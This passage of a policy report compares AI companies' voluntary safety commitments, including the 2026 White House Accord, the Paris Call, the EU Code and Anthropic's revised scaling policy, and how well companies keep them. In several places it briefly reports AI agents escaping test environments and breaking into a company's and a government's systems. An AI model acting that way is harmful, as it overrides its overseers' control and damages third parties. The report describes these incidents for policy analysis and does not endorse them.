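2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
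3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The wording about hacking followed real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached external systems during tests.

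Suppose another model breaks out of its test environment. The first layer should detect the escape, and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed and fix it. An outside auditor should later check whether the monitoring worked, and the board committee should confirm that the repair was made. But the Accord does not require the company to delay the model's release, or to tell the government or the public what happened. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

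AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the signatories were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. Most developers already had internal safety teams. The outside audit and the board committee may change company practice more, since the companies had mostly tested their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", according to Basu.

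Several technology leaders attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, AMD chief executive Lisa Su, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most surprising non-signatories, because both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Attending without signing does not by itself show that either company rejected the terms, since the White House may have wanted a short list of signatories and Bezos no longer runs Amazon.

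The Accord's text addresses many more companies than the six. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that the Accord purports to speak for companies "training and deploying frontier models". Relatively few companies train such models, but many more deploy them, and it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the four layers.

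### Auditors, publication and penalties

The Accord requires an independent auditor but does not define independence or say who is qualified. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and let it examine only a few of them, while the other might give a firm with no other ties to the company full access and the freedom to report problems. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules about who may carry them out.

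The Accord also does not require the company to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. The public may never learn what the auditor examined or left out, and a customer would need to know that before being reassured by a passed audit.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually settle some of these questions. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that such cooperation between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

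For two months the signatories had no deadlines. Administration officials met them on 3 December 2026 and announced some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing their internal controls by 31 December. They committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

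The deadlines should make it easier to see which companies are doing what they promised, at least if the companies announce that they have met them. The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it sets its own minimum standards for the controls. The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

Legislation may fill some of the gaps. California adopted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would include internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. Such laws can cover companies that never signed the Accord, as the AI Act covers those that decline the EU Code. Microsoft and Amazon could then face duties similar to those of the six signatories, with less freedom in how they meet them.

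### The Paris Call's company signatories

The Paris Call of November 2026 partly overlaps with the White House Accord. It asks frontier developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to support independent evaluation, and to develop ways to shut a model down when necessary, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Its promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results goes further than the Accord.

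Sources differ on how many companies signed. Libnanews counted seven, and the Dutch government's list has nine. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım*, the Canadian prime minister's office named ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Late additions may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the Canadian list has more companies than the Dutch one but fewer states.

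Among the largest developers, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not among the ten, and neither is any Chinese company. Four nonprofit or research organisations also signed, including SaferAI and LawZero.

The Call envisages that developers could restrict, pause or stop a model, but it gives no international authority the power to order them to, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global*. It also leaves open how anyone would stop a system running on many servers at once. This matters especially for models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are available to download, because a developer can shut down its own service but not a copy on somebody else's machine.

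The Call also leaves open how much an evaluator should see. Researchers say a rigorous audit needs deep access to a model, while companies argue that too much openness would expose weaknesses or sensitive data. For now, developers still control access in practice.

### US government access to models before release

The United States also has a voluntary arrangement for examining frontier models before the public can use them. President Trump ordered officials to create it on 2 June 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in August. The administration did not publish the terms, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together many of them from other reports and people familiar with the process.

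A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one it plans to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration review it. Meanwhile, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees may have only limited use of it. Limiting employees' use could matter as much as the government's tests, because an unreleased model can cause harm while it is still inside the company that built it. The escaped OpenAI agents that hacked another company in July were reportedly running in part on an unreleased model.

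The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision can be classified. A developer may therefore be unable to tell on its own whether its next model is covered.

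Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. That leaves out many of the strongest Chinese models, including those from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which are among the models that most worry US officials. Developers of open-weight models avoid a review, but some American companies fear they will lose customers to closed models that appear to have government approval.

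In September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, though they accepted that the government might need to keep some parts secret (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group; Public Citizen, a left-wing consumer group; and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour those companies and make it harder for Congress to write good laws. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

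How voluntary this arrangement is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict technology transfers to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Trump's order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

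Anthropic cannot have been penalised for rejecting the framework, because the companies did not agree to it until August. By then, every developer involved knew that the government could take a finished model off the market, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have offered their models for review without that pressure. If they all remain in the arrangement for years, fear of export controls may be part of the reason.

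### Nine companies compared

The table covers the five public pledges. It omits the US access framework because the government has not published its terms or a list of participants. "Full" means a company signed without a known exclusion, whether or not it has kept its promises. The Seoul column uses the first 16 signatories, the EU column the Commission's September 2026 list, and the Paris column the Canadian list of ten companies.

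| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| OpenAI | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Google | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Meta | Full | Full | None | Full | None |
| Microsoft | Full | Full | Full | None, but attended | Full |
| Amazon | Full | Full | Full | None, but its founder attended | None |
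| xAI | None | Full | Partial: safety chapter only | Full | None |
| Mistral | None | Full | Full | None | Full |
| DeepSeek | None | None | None | None | None |

Some missing signatures are easier to interpret than others. Meta had every chance to sign the EU Code and publicly refused. Mistral is probably missing from the two White House pledges because it is French and Washington was dealing mainly with American companies. Microsoft accepted independent evaluation in Paris six weeks after leaving the Accord unsigned, so an objection to outside scrutiny is unlikely to be the reason it didn't sign.

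DeepSeek's row does not represent all Chinese developers, since Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek has promised nothing in any of the five texts, and its open-weight models also appear to fall outside the American review. Of the arrangements described here, only the AI Act places duties on DeepSeek, and only for models it offers in the EU.

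## The reasons given for accepting some commitments and refusing others

In July 2025, Google and xAI both objected to how the EU's rules for AI models handled copyright. Google then signed all three chapters of the Code of Practice, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. A stated objection is therefore a weak predictor of what a company or government will sign. It is more informative when considered with the party's other decisions, especially what it did after its objection was addressed.

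### Meta, xAI and Google on the EU Code

Meta announced its refusal about a week after the European Commission published the Code. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also predicted that the Code would slow frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that build on it.

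The Code's text contradicts the point about scope. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) quotes a passage that presents the Code as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones". That seems legally correct, since nobody has to sign. But Meta has a practical point, because the Commission judges signatories mainly by whether they follow the Code. For example, the Act requires a developer to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the Code sets out particular ways to do it. A developer that already met the requirement another way might have to change its policy if it signed. Kaplan did not identify the measures he thought went too far, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen.

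Meta's objection also doesn't explain why it declined every chapter when it could have signed one, as xAI did. Meta doesn't oppose outside scrutiny in general, since it accepted external audits in the White House Accord of 2026. It may have found the Accord easier to accept because no regulator enforces it, but refusing the Code doesn't protect Meta from EU fines.

xAI said it supported AI safety but found other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, as Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025) reported. The distinction is coherent. Copyright rules protect authors and publishers, and a developer can dislike them while still thinking it should test whether its model helps people build weapons. It is less clear why xAI rejected the transparency chapter, since the Act already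 requires the information it covers. xAI had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, so the chapter it signed may have been the one that changed its plans least.

Google's list of complaints was at least as long as xAI's. It warned about departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and demands to disclose trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yet it signed the Code without opting out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, said the final version came closer than earlier ones to supporting Europe's economic goals (Kroet, 2025). The drafting process had apparently met some of Google's objections. Google also promised to work with the EU's AI Office on carrying out the Code,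 as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reported. It may have expected to achieve more by pressing its remaining complaints as a signatory than by refusing to sign.

### The dispute over private companies at the Council of Europe

After a long argument between the United States and the EU, the Council of Europe's negotiators agreed to let each party to the treaty choose how to deal with private companies. The EU wanted an opt-out rule, under which the treaty would cover a country's companies unless its government exempted them. The United States wanted an opt-in rule, under which the treaty would cover companies only if their government included them.

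A government could exempt its companies under either rule, but under an opt-out it would have to announce that a human-rights treaty did not apply to them. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) pointed out that the American proposal would spare the US government that embarrassment. It also reported that the United States had arranged for governments to draft the text behind closed doors, because the participating countries did not want their positions known.

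Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, gives the best account of the American reasons, drawing on interviews about the talks. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could do only what existing law allowed. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. A treaty that obliged the United States to regulate companies would have required a law that Congress might never pass, so American negotiators offered to bind only public bodies and contractors acting on their behalf.

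By January 2024 the talks were stuck. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Many European governments cared more about wide membership than about an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker text because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Negotiators adopted the opt-in approach, although the Commission secured a requirement that every party declare how it will address the risks from companies.

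The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the result a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it. Civil society groups had made the same argument during the talks. The *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators*, reproduced by ARTICLE 19, asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally.

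This concession got the United States to sign but not to ratify, and Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. A government with different aims took office less than five months after the signing, so the lack of ratification does not show that the Biden administration's reason was false.

The United States and the EU swapped roles on national security. American negotiators wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human-rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU demanded an exception for it, one of the convention's two largest, although it opposed the other. EU member states had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

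### Britain and the United States at Paris in 2025

Britain said it refused to sign the Paris summit declaration because the text was too weak. A government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave nearly the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Another minister told Parliament that Britain had worked hard to agree a text that balanced opportunity with security (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

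Few outsiders found this convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC it was hard to identify anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported speculation that Britain had sided with the United States to improve relations. The prime minister's office denied this, telling BusinessCloud, "This isn't about the US". The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a change of policy.

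Britain's later choices partly support its explanation. It signed the Paris Call of November 2026, which covers much of what Britain had said was missing, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But in February 2026 it had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation and was hardly clearer about global governance. Britain's earlier objection to vagueness in Paris should have applied to that declaration too.

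The United States gave no formal reason for refusing, but its reasons appear to have been nearly the opposite of Britain's, as the Law Gazette observed. In Paris, Vice President Vance attacked an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian states, according to DW. But the declaration regulated nobody, so a dislike of regulation doesn't fully explain the refusal. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions reports that American officials disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". If so, the United States rejected the declaration because of its politics rather than anything it required.

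### American and Chinese arguments about global governance

American officials have since argued more openly against international control of AI. At the New Delhi summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that people would not benefit from AI under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, so its objection at that point was evidently to institutions with power over AI, not to every joint statement.

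Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that elected representatives should make rules for their own people and that a "global regulator" would not make anyone prosperous, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios added that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand, and that international bodies should share good practice to help countries build their own expertise. President Trump put more emphasis on the race with China. He told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

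At Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI a very powerful technology that needed watching but rejected all global regulation, according to Key4Biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*. A Bloomberg report that month quoted him as opposing "robust" regulation. Strict American rules would be consistent with opposing global regulation but not with opposing robust regulation.

China has argued that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said in 2024 that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). In November 2026 he warned the Security Council against stretching the definition of national security and putting up technological barriers (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). These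 arguments suit China's interests, because the United States cites national security to justify limiting sales of advanced chips to China. At Shenzhen, President Xi asked for more cooperation on AI's risks while China was contesting those limits.

China did not sign the September 2026 call at its launch, although it supports the UN and the call asks UN members to explore a new international institution. It may have disliked the idea of verification, or seen a text launched by Finland and Norway as another case of a few countries writing the rules. China has also opened a bilateral AI dialogue with the United States. Asked whether this marked a change of position, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*.

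### Five explanations

The cost of compliance may explain some decisions to accept or refuse commitments, but not all. If cost decided the matter, parties would accept duties they already meet and refuse those that require expensive changes. The EU fits this pattern well, as it is the only party to have ratified the convention, and its officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy it. Companies fit it too. They said little in the negotiations once they saw that the convention would not bind them directly, and far fewer of them attended after the July 2023 draft. But cost cannot explain why the United States and Britain refused the 2025 Paris declaration, which would have cost them almost nothing, or why Google signed a Code that it expected to be costly.

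Fear of falling behind rivals would lead a party to refuse limits that slow it down alone, and make it more willing to accept limits that its competitors also accept. Trump's remarks about China fit the first pattern, and the six companies that signed the White House Accord together fit the second, although the Accord may not slow any of them much. Competition is a weaker explanation for Trump and Kratsios's rejection of global control, because a strong global regulator could restrain China as well. A government worried only about the race might offer to accept limits if China did, but neither man made such an offer. Competition also explains little about Meta's refusal, since the AI Act applies to Meta and its rivals alike.

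Concern for sovereignty and secrecy should lead parties to resist foreign inspectors, international regulators and demands for confidential information, even when these cost little. The American and Russian positions at the UN fit this prediction. Russia's representative told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua's report of the September meeting. Google's worry about trade secrets is a commercial version of the same concern. The Biden administration's attempt to bring national security into the Council of Europe convention is the hardest to explain this way, because it would have put some of the government's most secret work under treaty rules.

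Governments that need domestic approval can be expected to seek texts that fit their existing law, or to sign and then stall. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so a minority can block one. Presidents often avoid that vote by using executive agreements instead. According to Hoxtell, the American negotiators' main problem was the lack of any domestic law on companies, which an executive agreement would not have solved.

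The need for domestic approval explains less in other cases. A British government can usually ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons objects, yet Britain has not ratified the convention either. Summit declarations need no legislative vote, so the need for one cannot have prevented the United States from signing in Paris. Companies need no equivalent approval, although they may have to persuade their boards.

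Signing may also be an easy way to look responsible. If so, the texts that require least should have the widest support. The New Delhi declaration, with 88 supporters, is a good example, and the convention may be another. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that had negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty directed specifically at general-purpose AI. The convention's broader duties on risk would still cover such systems if those governments ratified it. But refusing can also improve a reputation among investors or voters who dislike regulation, so a concern for reputation can explain any decision unless someone specifies the audience beforehand.

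### What public statements cannot establish

Several of these explanations often predict the same decision. xAI would have declined the copyright chapter whether it wanted to save money, keep its training data secret or move faster than its rivals. Telling the explanations apart requires a case where they predict different decisions. Suppose a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities, and a pledge would let an outside laboratory watch. The extra cost is small, so a company concerned mainly with cost should agree, while one concerned mainly with secrecy should refuse. The White House Accord comes close, because the companies accepted outside auditors but did not promise to publish what the auditors found. That suggests secrecy matters to them, although a fear of bad publicity would have had the same result.

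Stated reasons can also be bargaining tactics. A negotiator who says that Congress will never agree can use that claim to ask the other side to give way, whether or not it is true. The American negotiators said something close to this and got most of what they wanted. Hoxtell's interviews help, but participants in a negotiation have reasons to present their own side's motives favourably.

Internal cost estimates or instructions to negotiators would be better evidence, but governments and companies rarely publish them. The next best evidence is what parties do when circumstances change. If Congress passed a law regulating AI companies and the United States still refused to apply the convention to them, the earlier lack of a domestic law would seem much less likely to have been the real obstacle.

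### The case for refusing

A refusal can be reasonable even if the stated reason is partly tactical. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and governments that write rules then may find them hard to change. If they wait until they know more, the technology's uses may be too entrenched to change. Hoxtell calls this the Collingridge dilemma. Some companies and technical experts told the Council of Europe in 2021 that rigid rules might fail to keep pace with AI.

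The convention gives them some support. During the negotiations, officials resisted detailed rules on research and argued that the treaty should concentrate on the use of AI, where they thought the risks to human rights arose. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 made the treaty's boundary look questionable little more than two years after the negotiators had settled it. But if the negotiators made a mistake, it was to leave too much out, as civil society groups had warned, so uncertainty about where the danger will arise can be a reason for broader rules as well as for fewer.

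Kratsios's argument about understanding is strongest against fixed technical limits. For example, if a treaty capped the computing power used to train a model, developers might find a way to get the same abilities with less. The argument is much weaker against shared testing and incident reports, which help governments understand the technology. Drafters can also write general principles and review them regularly, as the Council of Europe and the EU have tried to do, though such principles leave parties more room to do little.

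Other arguments for refusing are political. Voters can remove a national legislature that regulates badly, but they have much less influence over an international body. The United States told the Security Council in 2025 that overregulation might concentrate power as well as stifle innovation, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. An open refusal is also more honest than signing without intending to comply. Other governments can plan around a known holdout, but a false promise may lead them to take fewer precautions.

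The heads of the companies that would bear the cost of international rules have asked for some of them. At the September 2026 meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for common testing standards, better verification and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). This support makes it harder to argue that such rules would necessarily cripple the industry, but it does not prove that the rules would be good, because large developers might benefit from standards that smaller competitors struggle to meet.

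Leaving each country to regulate for its own people works poorly when the harm starts abroad. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australia can make its own systems more secure and prosecute offenders it can reach, but it needs the agreement of the company or the US government to send inspectors into an American laboratory before the next test.

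## Audits of whether AI companies keep their promises

Public evidence suggests that AI companies have kept only about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. They did best on promises they could keep by publishing something, and much worse on securing their models and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Four of the largest developers have since weakened or dropped a more demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

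### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

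OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Results for individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
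| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, but companies would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The commitment with the highest average, 92%, was to label AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and mostly passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than on any other commitment.

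The lowest average score was for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average could not have exceeded 21%, and the lower figure must be closer to the true average.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't necessarily mean the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. That reason hardly applies to rewards for outsiders who find flaws, which had the second-lowest average score (34%), because companies need to publicize those rewards to attract reports.

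The method could also produce generous scores. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 30 indicators count equally, so a company can make up for failing to test for biological weapons by supporting a training programme for workers.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores show which companies were careful but are weak evidence that signing made them more so. Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing how conduct changed at companies that signed with how it changed at similar companies that did not. Nobody has done this for the White House commitments, and it would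 be difficult because nearly all the leading American developers signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they have done about each commitment, including what they changed.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, a promise that is unusually easy to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks. By that count, at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had missed the deadline by more than a year.

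According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by June 2026, but Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had not.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, describe how the company will protect model weights, and give conditions for halting deployment or development. The companies made similar promises, but a company could publish an excellent policy without following it.

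The Safety Index also covers conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The three leaders earned B grades for sharing information but D grades for preparing to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Wang and colleagues also found that companies did better at disclosure than at harder safety work. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company.

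Which commitments a company signed did not predict its grade well. Mistral signed the whole EU Code of Practice and came last, while Meta signed none of it and came fourth. xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, yet received a D for its safety framework and a D- for risk assessment. Nine companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and the EU could not fine any of them until August 2026, after evidence collection had ended. But these results do not support the idea that a company that signs only the safety part of an agreement will focus its efforts on safety.

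The Index is limited as an audit of promises because the experts graded companies against their own view of adequate safety, so a company can fail without breaking any commitment. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The experts also could not verify what companies told them, and they did not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

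Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about some grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

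### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the company said then that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

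Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The recommendations now include security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, which the 2025 version had required for the most capable models. Anthropic kept its existing protections, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

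Anthropic's old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. These exceptions were in a footnote, and according to Williams and Freund, many people thought the promise was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

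The table compares the two policies for a model that can greatly accelerate AI research and does not yet have adequate safeguards.

| Situation | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Hold the model back | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every rival with a similar model has strong safeguards | Hold the model back | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
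| A rival has a similar model and weak safeguards | Hold the model back, unless Anthropic uses the exception | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the most realistic case, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy also changed most in this case. Anthropic's default used to be strict safeguards, but it now starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to raise them.

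Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on all developers together. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The company also argued that the old policy gave employees a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force a costly pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Had the model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to make a formal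 case that it had made the risks of a model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and the requirement. That sequence fits Anthropic's account of the incentive, but it also fits the explanation that the company dropped a promise that was about to become burdensome. In its favour, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, before the threshold required one.

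Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They argue that if Anthropic would not pause, dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and using the exception. One of the Safety Index's experts was harsher, writing that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

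Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a false one, but Anthropic could drop its remaining promises for the same reason. It had responded similarly to an earlier lapse in 2024, when it admitted completing a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline and extended the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing, but a company that can rewrite a rule after breaking it can nearly always claim to be complying.

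In place of the lost promise, Anthropic agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's rewards programme combined. Anthropic judged its own success, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

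Anthropic then slowed its AI development without being required to. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

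Anthropic had dropped its promise, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind, but the delay suggests that a developer can sometimes slow down alone for a while without falling too far behind. The company's shares rose by almost 16% that day, though share prices move for many reasons. But a six-week delay is much shorter than an open-ended pause, and the managers who chose it can end it. In the same essay, Amodei called for government rules that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. These rules would hold every developer to something close to the promise that Anthropic had dropped.

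### Safeguards that depend on rivals

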